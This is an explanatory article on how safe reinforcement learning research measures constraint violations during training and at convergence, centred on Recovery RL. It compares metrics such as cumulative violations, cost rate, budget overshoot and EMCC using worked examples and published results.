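# Measuring constraint violations during training in recovery-based safe reinforcement learning

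## What is a training-time violation, and how does a recovery policy try to prevent it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. An episode is a run of steps from a starting state to an end point. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, usually by giving each possible action a probability. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Training gradually changes the policy to increase the expected return.

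Some errors made during training can do harm. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product. Some of the movements it tries could damage the arm or the plant around it, or hurt people working nearby. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of the field that tries to limit such events.

Recovery-based methods use one policy to pursue the task and another to take control when a learned predictor signals danger and steer the agent back to safer states. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) proposed the version that later work on recovery policies uses as its reference point. The main claim for the approach is that the agent breaks fewer safety constraints while it is still learning. This claim needs careful checking because researchers use "violation" to mean two different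 things, and because a count taken during training can differ greatly from one taken at the end.

### The cost budget and the two meanings of "violation"

Most of the field states the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A CMDP keeps the reward for the task and adds a separate signal, the cost, for safety. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced the Safety Gym benchmark, use this form:

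maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the cost cₜ is 1 if the agent does something unsafe at that step and 0 otherwise. The sums run over one episode, and E stands for the average over many episodes. The cost budget d is the largest expected cost per episode that the designer allows. Other papers discount the cost, or use several costs with a budget for each.

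Ray and colleagues argue against simply subtracting a penalty from the reward, because the designer would have to guess before training how much task performance to trade for safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Even a fixed penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not ensure safety during training.

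A violation can mean a single unsafe event, such as a robot hitting a wall or dropping an object, or it can mean that a policy or an episode accumulates more cost than the budget allows. The same behaviour can be a violation under one definition and not the other. In the *CRAX* benchmark (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a policy counts as safe when its average episode cost stays below 25. If each unsafe step costs 1, a policy that spends 20 steps in a forbidden area every episode is safe by that standard, but counting events would give 20 violations per episode. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) also uses a budget, d, and measures violation as the policy's expected cost minus d, which is positive only when the expected cost exceeds the budget.

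The two usages are formally closer than they look. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) places Recovery RL among methods with state constraints, which tell the agent to keep out of a set of unsafe states, and places budget methods under expected cumulative constraints. But both kinds of constraint limit an expected sum, and the size of the limit affects how much protection it gives. If each unsafe step costs 1, the chance of at least one unsafe step in an episode cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.05 therefore keeps that chance to at most 5%, while a budget of 25 puts no limit on it.

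Recovery RL uses a strict formulation in which each episode stops at the first violation. The cost of an episode is therefore either 0 or 1, and the expected (undiscounted) cost is the probability of a violation, so it is natural to count events. A training-time violation is then a single unsafe event while the agent is still learning, regardless of what the final policy does.

### Safe at the end, unsafe on the way

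The constraint in a CMDP applies to a policy, but a training run goes through many policies before the final one. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 episodes with a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The agent averages 60 unsafe steps per episode in the first 300 episodes and 20 in the remaining 700. The final policy is within budget, but the run has produced 32,000 unsafe steps, 18,000 of them in the first 300 episodes.

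*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) distinguishes methods that protect the agent during training from methods that violate constraints during training and only later arrive at a compliant policy. The problem statement in *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) adopts the stricter aim that the safety constraint should hold throughout training as well as at convergence.

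A policy's final success rate doesn't show how many unsafe events occurred during training. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a real Franka arm to plug in a USB connector in three-hour sessions. With no safety layer, training averaged 56 unsafe events per session, and the final policy succeeded in 71% of trials. With a recovery policy and a standard safety predictor, the average fell by over a third, to 35, while the final success rate was about the same, at 68%.

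Whether training-time violations matter depends on where the training happens. In a simulator, a crash only requires a reset. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, point out that developers now train robot controllers over hundreds of thousands of episodes in parallel simulation, where failures do no damage. If the policy then stops learning before anyone loads it onto a robot, only the final policy can cause real harm.

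Violations on hardware cause real harm. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that real systems have no separate training environment, so the agent has to act safely the whole time. The damage can be gradual. The legged robot in *The Open Ant* (2026) slowly wore holes in its feet while it learned. Violations also delay learning. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe a robot that tips over a milk carton while trying to take it out of a fridge, and then collects no more experience until somebody has wiped up the milk and put the carton back.

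Researchers still have reason to train on real machines because simulators are imperfect. In early tests with the Open Ant, a policy earned high reward in simulation through behaviour that the physical robot could not reproduce. Even so, most experiments that count training-time violations run in simulators, where collisions are harmless but represent ones that would do damage in the real world.

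### How Recovery RL works

Recovery RL has three learned parts. The task policy is trained to earn reward without regard to safety. The safety critic estimates how likely a violation is, given a state and an action. The recovery policy picks actions that minimize this estimate.

During pretraining, before the agent starts its task, the safety critic and the recovery policy train on recorded examples of violations. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded these by placing the agent at random points and driving it into the nearest obstacle. The recordings don't need to show a completed task. The violations in them are real, but they are not included in the later count of training-time violations.

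**The safety critic.** Recovery RL takes its critic from Srinivasan and colleagues. The critic is a neural network whose output lies between 0 and 1, an estimate of the discounted probability of a future violation. For each recorded step, training pulls the output towards a target:

c + (1 − c)γQ

In this formula, c is the cost in the current state, Q is the critic's own estimate for the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor for risk, separate from the one for reward. If the current state is a violation, c is 1 and the episode is over, so the factor (1 − c) removes the next estimate and the target is 1. If the current state is safe, c is 0 and the target is γ times the next estimate.

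Repeating this update over many steps spreads the warning of a collision back to earlier states. In Navigation 1, a task where a point has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ to 0.8. The correct value is then 0.8 one step before a certain collision, 0.64 two steps before, 0.33 five steps before and 0.26 six steps before. A larger γ gives earlier warnings, but if γ is too large, high values spread to so much of the map that the critic's values barely differ between safe and unsafe states.

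The critic's estimate also depends on which policy it evaluates. In Recovery RL, the critic evaluates the combined policy, in which the recovery policy can take over from the task policy. *RECREG* (2026), a later recovery method, instead computes its safe region from the backup policy alone. Srinivasan and colleagues had a practical reason to evaluate the policy with its safeguard in place, because a critic trained on data from a reckless policy can rate a cautious action as dangerous merely because a reckless one followed it.

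At every step, the task policy proposes an action and the critic scores its risk. If the score is at or below the risk threshold, the agent takes the proposed action. If the score is higher, the agent takes an action from the recovery policy instead.

Take Navigation 1 again, where the threshold is 0.3. The task policy proposes a move that the critic scores at 0.10, and the agent makes the move. Some steps later, when the agent is closer to an obstacle, the task policy proposes a move to the right that the critic scores at 0.45. That is above 0.3, so the recovery policy moves the agent left instead. On the next step, the task policy proposes another move and regains control if that move scores 0.3 or less.

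With γ at 0.8, a score of 0.45 could mean a 56% chance of a collision on the next step or a 70% chance of one two steps away. It does not mean a 45% chance of collision, because the score is discounted. The threshold and the discount together also determine how early recovery can start. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps scores 0.33 and triggers recovery, but one six steps away scores 0.26 and does not.

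The rule never checks the recovery policy's own action against the threshold. A violation can still occur if the critic underestimates the risk of a dangerous action and no switch happens, or if the switch happens but the recovery policy fails to bring the agent back to safety. The algorithm therefore doesn't guarantee zero violations. How well it works in practice depends on the learned critic and recovery policy, which are both least reliable where data are scarce.

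The recovery policy has two versions. The model-free version is a network trained directly to lower the critic's score. The model-based version learns to predict how the environment responds to actions, then plans several steps ahead and picks the action sequence with the lowest total risk.

In the example, the task policy proposed "right", but after the switch the agent went left. If the training data records only "left", the task policy never learns what its own proposal led to, and it may keep proposing "right" at the same spot indefinitely. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel the action, so that the task policy trains on "proposed right, ended up on the left, received this reward". For the task policy, this is equivalent to training in an environment where attempts to move towards an obstacle carry the agent away from it. The critic and the recovery policy train on the action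 the agent actually took, since they have to learn what that action does. When the researchers turned relabelling off, the agent rarely completed its task.

The trick suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from data that another policy produced. Recovery RL uses an algorithm of this kind for its task policy. Daneshmand and colleagues show that the trick biases the updates of on-policy algorithms, a widely used family that assumes the current policy chose every action in the data.

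All three parts go on learning during the task, from every new step, and that includes the steps that end in a violation.

### The single-policy rivals

The main alternatives train one policy on both goals at once. Lagrangian methods reward the policy for return minus λ times cost, raising the weight λ when cost exceeds the budget and lowering it when cost falls below. The weight changes only after the cost has been incurred, and Belouadah and colleagues describe the result as alternating between unsafe periods and excessive caution. Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) limits each update to policies close to the current one and looks among them for the policy with the highest return whose predicted cost stays within d.

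CPO was designed to keep every policy during training close to the constraint limit, and its designers proved a bound on how far one update can overshoot it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues nonetheless list CPO among the methods that violate constraints during training and satisfy them only at the end. Even if CPO worked perfectly, it would only enforce a budget, and an agent that uses the whole budget in every episode still satisfies the CMDP. Daneshmand and colleagues distinguish budget methods, which they consider suited to problems where some failures are tolerable, from their own recovery method, which aims to avoid every fall.

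Thananjeyan and colleagues narrowed this difference in their own comparison. Their Lagrangian baseline had to keep the safety critic's score below the same risk threshold that triggers the switch in Recovery RL, instead of keeping episode cost within a budget. It also used a critic pretrained on the same recorded violations.

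## How are violations counted during learning, and how at convergence?

A training run produces a cost at each step, and researchers reduce these costs to a single number in several ways. The choice of measure matters because two measures can rank the same runs in opposite orders, as three invented runs illustrate. Each run lasts 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, every unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the cost budget d is 25 per episode.

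- Run A costs 25 in every episode.
- Run B alternates between 0 and 50.
- Run C costs 150 in each of the first ten episodes and 5 in each of the other 90.

### Adding up every unsafe step

Cumulative violations are the running total of unsafe events since training began. If each unsafe step costs 1, the total after T steps is

V(T) = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T

Ray and colleagues found no agreed practice in earlier work. Some papers from 2017 and 2018 counted every entry into an undesired state. Others, including the one that introduced CPO, plotted cost over training and preferred the method whose curve had fewer or smaller spikes. Ray and colleagues favoured counting and wanted the count to cover everything the agent did in training, not just separate test episodes. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) uses the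 total count as its main criterion. Its method resembles Recovery RL, with a "shield" policy in the role of the recovery policy.

The total number of violations is a suitable measure when each violation does harm, as collisions do, and it needs no budget. But it grows with the length of training, so it only gives a fair comparison between runs with the same number of steps. An agent can also keep its total low by learning slowly. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with a speed limit. After 100,000 steps, the three model-free baselines, including PPO, a standard algorithm with no safety constraint, had no violations because the agents had not yet learned to run. After a million steps, PPO had broken the limit in 378 of its 1,000 episodes, and PPO-Lagrangian,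 which adds an adjustable penalty for cost, had broken it in 108.

Ma and colleagues count episodes that exceed the cost limit, not unsafe steps. By their count, Run A has no violations, Run B has 50 and Run C has 10. An episode that exceeds the limit by one unit counts the same as one that exceeds it by a thousand.

A single total also merges different kinds of harm. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues propose keeping a separate count for each of the K constraints alongside the overall total:

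J = (Σ c₁(sᵢ, aᵢ), Σ c₂(sᵢ, aᵢ), …, Σ c_K(sᵢ, aᵢ))

Each sum is over all states s and actions a in the run. They recommend plotting all K counts during training and again once the system is in operation. If a robot learned to avoid obstacles by overworking its motors, its collision count would fall and its temperature violation count would rise, while the total might barely change. In Safety Gym's experiments, a step in which the robot hits two objects adds only one to the total.

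**The slope of the violation curve.** Plotting V(T) against training time gives a curve that can never fall, and its slope over any stretch is the rate of new violations:

slope = (V(T₂) − V(T₁)) / (T₂ − T₁)

Ma and colleagues looked at the slope of the cumulative violation curve for Car-Racing, a driving task where the agent should never skid. The cost limit is 0, so an agent that knows nothing about driving is bound to violate it at first. PPO-Lagrangian had 101 violations after 200 episodes and still had 101 after 1,000, so its curve was flat over the last 800 episodes. FOCOPS, another constrained method, went from 172 to 581, averaging 0.86 violations per episode in the first 200 episodes and 0.51 in the remaining 800.

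A curve can be flat because the agent has learned to drive safely or because it has stopped driving. PPO-Lagrangian ended with a return of −3.2, worse than the 3.9 of a random policy. Ma and colleagues therefore compared slopes only among versions of their own method that had learned to drive. The slope also leaves out violations before the stretch it covers. Over the last 90 episodes of Run C, the slope is 5 unsafe steps per episode, which doesn't reflect the 1,500 unsafe steps in the first ten episodes.

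### Cost rate

Ray and colleagues divide the total by the number of environment steps:

ρ = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T) / T

They call this choice potentially controversial and give several reasons for it. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened. The rate is easier to interpret than a raw total, and it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. It also relates simply to the budget, since the average training episode stayed within budget when ρL ≤ d, where ρ is the cost rate, L is the average episode length and d is the budget. With 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25, the target cost rate is 0.025.

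A low cost rate can still mean many unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps, so a run that exactly met the target would contain 250,000 unsafe steps. They also acknowledge that a long run can dilute a bad start. If Run C continued for another 900 episodes at a cost of 5 each, its total cost would rise from 1,950 to 6,450, but its cost rate would fall from 0.0195 to about 0.0065.

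### The cost of the final policy

Measures taken at convergence evaluate the final policy's behavior and exclude what happened during training. The usual measure is the final policy's average episode cost, E[Σ cₜ], which is the quantity that the CMDP limits. Run C's average is 5, the lowest of the three runs.

Researchers estimate cost at convergence in different ways. Tomilin and colleagues run the final policy for 128 evaluation episodes. Belouadah and colleagues use the last 100 epochs of training, where an epoch is one round of collecting data and updating the policy. The choice of window can change the result. Run B's last cost is 50 if it stops after a high-cost episode and 0 if it stops one episode earlier. Its average cost over the last ten episodes is 25, so it passes.

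The final evaluation may also test a different controller from the one that ran during training. In training, Yu and colleagues replace a dangerous action with the shield policy's action. In evaluation, they search mixtures of the two actions, in steps of a tenth, for one they estimate to be safe, which sacrifices less reward. Their training count and evaluation cost therefore measure different ways of choosing actions, even when the networks are the same.

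### Counting only what exceeds the budget

Budget overshoot ignores cost up to d and counts only the excess. Tomilin and colleagues average it over training and divide by the budget. They call the result "CumViol", short for cumulative violation, although it is an average and not a running total:

CumViol = 1 / (d(T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ max(Ĉ(t) − d, 0) dt

The integral runs from T₀ to T₁, the start and end of training, and Ĉ(t) is the episode cost when the policy is evaluated after t steps. A value of 0 means the policy was within budget at every evaluation. A value of 0.5 means its cost exceeded the budget by half the budget on average. In Run B, half the episodes exceed the budget by 25, and in Run C, a tenth exceed it by 125. The average excess is 12.5 in both runs, so both score 0.5. Run A scores 0.

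This measure can reveal violations that a final evaluation misses. Tomilin and colleagues compared four constrained methods on a CRAX task in which a simulated humanoid has to walk under a speed limit. All four ended within budget, but three had exceeded it during training, and one of these, P3O, had an average overshoot larger than the whole budget. A score of 0 is not always evidence of safe training. On two other tasks, no method ever exceeded the budget, but PPO without any constraint also ended within it, so the budget was too loose to test the methods.

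Belouadah and colleagues measure how often the policy is over budget and how long it stays there. Let Cₖ be the average episode cost in epoch k. Their violation frequency is

VF = (number of epochs with Cₖ > d) / (number of epochs)

where both counts start only after the first 30% of training. Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within budget, averaged over all such violations. The return to safety here comes from further training, not from a recovery policy.

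Time to safety distinguishes a method that corrects itself quickly from one that drifts. On three locomotion tasks, Belouadah and colleagues' own method needed between 2.3 and 7.5 epochs on average, and it took longer where small changes in the policy had a large effect on cost. But both of their measures treat an epoch with a cost of 26 the same as one with a cost of 260. Violation frequency also leaves out the first 30% of training, when an untrained agent may do the most damage. This is reasonable for studying whether a method settles down, but it makes violation frequency a poor measure of safety during training. For example, Run C has a violation frequency of 0 despite ten episodes at six times the budget.

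### How the three runs compare

The table treats each episode as one epoch. Time to safety covers the whole run.

| Measure | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative violations | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,950 |
| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.0195 |
| Average cost of the last ten episodes | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Mean overshoot as a share of the budget | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of all episodes over budget | 0% | 50% | 10% |
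| Violation frequency after the first 30% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Time to safety, in episodes | no violation | 1 | 10 |

If every unsafe step damages the robot, Run C is the best run because it has 550 fewer unsafe steps than either of the others. If no episode should exceed the budget, Run A is the best and Run C is hard to justify. Run B never beats Run A on these measures, and it beats Run C only on time to safety. Total cost and cost rate don't distinguish Run A from Run B, and mean overshoot doesn't distinguish Run B from Run C.

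The scores for Run B also depend on the size of the averaging window. If each epoch contained two episodes, every epoch would have an average cost of 25, and both the overshoot and the violation frequency would fall to zero. Those scores would be correct if a single policy cost 0 or 50 by chance, each half the time, because its expected cost of 25 satisfies the CMDP constraint. But if training keeps switching between a cautious policy and a reckless one, averaging hides the fact that half of the policies break the constraint.

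### The argument over cost rate

Ray and colleagues considered measuring only the cost above the budget but rejected the idea. They reasoned that equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk, so an unsafe step within the budget should count as much as one beyond it. Under this measure, Run A, with 2,500 violations, gets the same perfect score as a run with no unsafe steps.

The same paper also gives a reason to count only the cost above the budget. Ray and colleagues explain that they prefer constraints to a weighted mix of objectives because a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further brings no useful gain in safety. If the budget marks that point, cost below it is harmless and only the excess should count. Each position is reasonable for some kinds of cost. A robot that hits 25 people has done harm 25 times, whatever the budget is,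 while a motor that runs slightly warm for 25 steps may suffer no damage.

Ray and colleagues also concede that cost rate does not capture oscillation. A run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady run, as with runs A and B, although the unstable run is clearly less desirable. They still judge cost rate to be a good measure on balance.

Theoretical work on CMDPs treats this weakness as more serious. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) separates two ways of adding up violations over K episodes. In simplified form, with Cₖ now the expected cost of the policy in episode k, they are:

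weak violation = Σ (Cₖ − d)

strong violation = Σ max(Cₖ − d, 0)

An episode below budget can offset one above it in the weak violation, but not in the strong violation. If each episode's cost in the example is the expected cost of its policy, Run A scores 0 on both measures, Run B has a weak violation of 0 and a strong violation of 1,250, and Run C has a weak violation of −550 and a strong violation of 1,250. Run C therefore has a lower weak violation than Run A, even though Run A never exceeds the budget. Ray and colleagues' test, ρL ≤ d, is equivalent to checking whether the weak violation, computed from observed costs, is zero or less. CumViol is the strong violation, averaged and divided by the budget.

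Theorists want the sum to grow more slowly than the number of episodes, K, so that the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that, with such a bound on the strong sum, its algorithm exceeds the budget by at least ε in at most on the order of √K/ε episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. A bound on the weak sum does not guarantee this, because the agent can alternate forever between violations and excessive caution.

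In the experiments in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), standard versions of the algorithms scored better on the weak measure than versions modified to damp oscillation. But the standard versions' policies kept swinging in and out of the budget, so their strong violation grew in proportion to the number of episodes. Adjusting the learning rate didn't fix this, and a larger rate only made the swings faster.

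Guarantees on the strong measure are harder to obtain. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the strong measure much more reasonable and describes an earlier Lagrangian-type algorithm whose strong violation could grow as fast as T^0.93, where T is the number of episodes. The paper's target was √T. Ignoring constants, the two rates give violations of about 5,200 and 100 after 10,000 episodes.

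These results concern idealised algorithms, but in any training run, costs below the budget can cancel out costs above it. This matters most for Lagrangian methods, because their cost tends to oscillate around the budget. Comparing methods only by cost rate can make Lagrangian methods look steadier than they are.

For recovery methods that aim at zero violations (d = 0), the weak sum, the strong sum and the total cost are equal, because cost is never negative and so there are no negative terms to cancel positive ones. CumViol can't be used in this case because it divides by the budget, which is zero.

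### Counting consecutive unsafe steps

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, criticize cost rate for a different reason. They argue that one long stay in a dangerous area is worse than several brief ones, even if the total is the same. Their example compares two paths near a forbidden zone that have similar total costs, but the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps is 8 on one path and 3 on the other. They argue that the agent also learns more on the second path because it explores the edge of the zone.

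Their measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. They take each episode in a rollout, the batch of experience collected between updates, and divide its longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps by the episode's length. The highest value in the rollout is its score:

MCC = max over episodes of (longest unsafe stretch / episode length)

EMCC = average of MCC over rollouts

The average score is calculated separately for each third of training, so that safe behaviour near the end doesn't obscure dangerous behaviour at the start. The average can also be limited to the highest scores, to focus on the worst behaviour.

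EMCC depends on how unsafe steps are grouped within an episode, not just on how many there are. In Run B, an episode with 50 unsafe steps would score 0.05 if the steps were consecutive and 0.001 if they were all isolated.

Eckel and colleagues tested the measure on a small task of their own, in which the agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle without entering it. Episodes last at most 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, a method that constrains the average of the worst outcomes, had the same cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. Methods with equal cost rates can therefore have very different patterns of unsafe behaviour. The final policies ranked in the opposite order, with CPO's average cost at 8.28, well over the limit, and WCSAC's at almost zero.

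An unsafe agent can also have a low EMCC. On three of the four levels, a Lagrangian method called TRPO-Lag had or tied for the lowest EMCC in the last third of training. Its agent had learned to ignore the constraint and drive straight through the forbidden zone, at a cost of about 9 per episode. Its EMCC was low because a direct crossing is short, and nine unsafe steps out of 50 give a score of only 0.18. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

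Rollout size also affects the score. In these experiments, on-policy methods collected at least ten episodes per rollout and off-policy methods collected one, so only the on-policy score is the worst of several episodes. This puts CPO at a disadvantage against WCSAC, so CPO's lower score is still convincing. The same difference makes the result hard to interpret in another task, which uses rollouts of 20 episodes. In the last third of training, the off-policy Lagrangian method SAC-Lag had an EMCC of 0.21, against 0.58 for TRPO-Lag. Yet a third of all SAC-Lag's training steps were unsafe, compared with only 17% of TRPO-Lag's. All of these figures average just three seeds.

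### When the first violation ends the episode

Recovery RL stops an episode at its first violation, and Yu and colleagues do the same during training. Each of these episodes can therefore contain at most one violation, so the total number of violations equals the number of episodes with a violation.

Suppose the three example runs had stopped each episode at its first unsafe step and the agents had otherwise behaved the same. Runs A and C would each have 100 violations, because every one of their episodes contains an unsafe step. Run B, which looked worst on most measures, would now look best with only 50, because half its episodes have no unsafe steps. With a budget of 25, overshoot would be zero for all three runs, because no episode could have more than one violation.

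Early stopping also shortens episodes, so violation rates per episode and per step can rank two robots differently. Suppose two robots each train for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The first crashes at step 900 of every episode. The second crashes at step 50 in 60 episodes and completes the other 40. The first robot crashes more often per episode (1 versus 0.6), but the second crashes more often per 1,000 steps (about 1.4 versus 1.1).

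| | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 100 | 60 |
| Steps taken | 90,000 | 43,000 |
| Crashes per episode | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Crashes per 1,000 steps | 1.11 | 1.40 |

The second robot has fewer violations per episode but more per step, so it would look safer than the first on a plot of cumulative violations against episodes and less safe on a plot against steps. Violations per episode make sense if each episode is one attempt at a job, and violations per step make sense if the robot has to operate for a fixed number of hours. A violation count therefore means little unless the researchers also say whether they fixed the number of episodes or the number of steps.

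EMCC also changes meaning if an episode ends at the first unsafe step. The longest unsafe stretch is then always one step, so the score is 1 divided by the episode's length. A crash at step 10 scores 0.1, and a crash at step 500 scores 0.002. EMCC then measures how soon the earliest crash in each rollout happened, not how long the agent stayed in danger.

Counts from training and evaluation may also be on different scales. Yu and colleagues end an episode at the first violation in training but let it continue in evaluation, where most of their tasks last 1,000 steps. A policy that drives into a hazard and stays there adds 1 to the training count but could add several hundred to the evaluation cost. The two curves therefore can't show whether the policy was safer in training than in evaluation.

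An episode that ends early for a reason other than a violation can have a deceptively low cost. Eckel and colleagues found an example in Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to obey a speed limit and the episode ends if it falls. Early in training, TRPO-Lag had a lower episode cost than SAC-LB, an off-policy method, but its episodes were much shorter, which left less time for cost to accumulate. They warn that an agent might learn to keep its episode cost down by ending episodes early.

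By EMCC, which adjusts for episode length, TRPO-Lag was less safe than SAC-LB in the first third of training, at 0.85 against 0.76. That gap is weak evidence, because TRPO-Lag's score is the worst of ten episodes and SAC-LB's comes from only one. Over all of training, TRPO-Lag was far safer by cost rate, at 0.17 against 0.73.

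## How are violations and return reported together?

An agent can keep its violations low by doing almost nothing, as the Car-Racing example showed. Daneshmand and colleagues saw the same in some altered versions of their method that failed to learn. Researchers therefore report violations together with return or task successes, either as separate figures or as a single score. Separate figures keep more information but often don't show which method is better. A single score always ranks the methods, but the ranking can depend on how the researchers built the score.

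### Paired curves and paired numbers

The simplest format is a set of learning curves over the same training steps. For each Safety Gym task, Ray and colleagues plot average return, average episode cost and cost rate, with a dashed line marking the target on the two cost plots. A reader can see when violations happened and whether return was rising at the time. Recent changes are hard to see on a plot of cumulative violations, so *SAFER* (2022), which trains agents on previously learned skills, also plots violations over the last 1,000 steps.

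Curves averaged over seeds don't show whether high return and low cost occurred in the same run. For example, with a cost budget of 25, one of two seeds might end with a return of 20 and a cost of 45, and the other with a return of 0 and a cost of 5. The average curves would end at a return of 10 and a cost of 25, which looks like a moderately useful policy that just meets the budget, but neither seed produced such a policy. A scatter plot with one point per seed would make this obvious.

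Some papers reduce each curve to a number. Tomilin and colleagues pair CumViol, their measure of average budget overshoot, with reward efficiency:

RewEff = 1 / (R*(T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ R̂(t) dt

Here R̂(t) is the return after t steps, the integral runs over the whole of training, and R* is the best final return that any of the compared methods reached on the task. Both numbers cover the same period, all of training. But a method whose return rises linearly from zero to R* scores 0.5, the same as one that stays at half of R* throughout. The score also depends on which methods are compared, because adding one with a final return above R* lowers the scores of all the others.

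*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a table that lists each method's average return over the last 100 training steps alongside the percentage of policies during training that met the constraint. The percentage shows whether a method was usually safe during training, but not how badly the other policies violated the constraint or whether they came early or late.

### Safety Gym's dominance rule

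Ray and colleagues rank agents in two stages. Any agent that fails to satisfy the constraint is worse than every agent that satisfies it, however high its return. Between two agents that satisfy it and have trained for the same number of steps, A dominates B if

R(A) ≥ R(B) and ρ(A) ≤ ρ(B), with at least one of the two strict,

where R is return and ρ is cost rate. The rule needs no exchange rate between return and safety, but it leaves many pairs unranked.

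To compare algorithms across tasks, Ray and colleagues divide each agent's return and cost rate by those of PPO without a constraint, then average the results. Over all 18 constrained tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.331 and a cost rate of 0.265, while PPO-Lagrangian had 0.240 and 0.245. Neither dominates, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return but also the higher cost rate. On a recommended subset of six tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian does dominate, with a much higher return and a cost rate of 0.322 against PPO-Lagrangian's 0.323. That result depends on a cost-rate difference of 0.001, which is too small to be meaningful with three seeds per task.

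The first stage of the rule also requires judgement. Ray and colleagues measure violation as the final cost above the budget and count anything below the budget as zero. Noise can therefore only push the average up, so a method whose true cost equals the budget will score slightly above zero. They accept averages "within noise of zero", and both Lagrangian methods pass, at about 0.02. CPO fails at 0.593, so it ranks below both despite a return of 0.784.

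An agent that does nothing useful is hard to dominate under this rule. On the tasks with Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian had an average return of 0.0 and a cost rate of 0.218. TRPO-Lagrangian had a slightly higher return, 0.054, but it doesn't dominate PPO-Lagrangian because its cost rate was also higher, at 0.277.

The rule can also favor a run that was dangerous early in training. In the previous section, Run C has ten costly early episodes but a lower cost rate than Run A. Both final policies satisfy the constraint, so Run C would dominate Run A if their returns were equal. Ray and colleagues present the rule as one of several reasonable choices and say that other rules will suit other situations.

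### Plotting return against violations

Another format plots violations on one axis and return on the other. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses return against cumulative violations as its main criterion. A reader who can tolerate, say, 50 crashes can look up the return each method had reached by that point. The plot leaves out the number of training steps, so the reader can't tell whether one method needed ten times as many as another.

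Researchers can also repeat training at several settings of a safety parameter and plot the final results for each setting. Thananjeyan and colleagues did this on Object Extraction, a simulated task where a robot must lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it. They varied the risk threshold for Recovery RL and the penalty weight for several competing methods, then plotted total successes and violations at the end of training. *SAFER* has a similar plot for one task, made by varying a limit on the agent's actions.

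These sweeps matter because most methods have a setting that trades return for safety. In *Imagining the Near Future*, a larger penalty for unsafe states gave substantially fewer violations but slower learning. When Daneshmand and colleagues raised the weight of one term in their method from 0.001 to 0.01, average reward on HalfCheetah rose from 4,770 to 5,886, and average falls rose from 33 to 142. They kept the lower weight because they cared more about avoiding falls. Reporting only one weight would make the method look either safer or better at earning reward, depending on the weight chosen.

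If one method's curve of return against violations lies above another's across the whole range, it is the better method however heavily the user weighs violations. If the curves cross, which method is better depends on how many violations the user can accept. A curve with only a few points may leave out the settings where a method does best.

### Comparing at matched safety

If two methods are equally safe, the one with the higher return is better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* to compare their recovery method with Recovery RL. They chose a different risk threshold for each method so that the final policies would be about equally safe. Their method trains the safety critic on the recovery policy alone, so that it blocks only actions that lead to dead ends. A dead end is a state from which no policy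 can avoid a violation, such as when a car is too close to a wall to brake in time.

Choosing thresholds separately is sensible because the same threshold can be stricter for one critic than for another. In a separate test on one Safety Gym task, lowering the threshold reduced both return and violations for both methods. Using equal thresholds could therefore make one agent more conservative than the other and skew the comparison.

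The match was only rough. Zhang and colleagues tested the trained policies on 500 random episodes per task and found these violation rates:

| Task | Recovery RL | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| DynamicEnv | 0% | 1.8% |
| PointGoal1 | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| CarGoal1 | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 22.0% | 4.8% |

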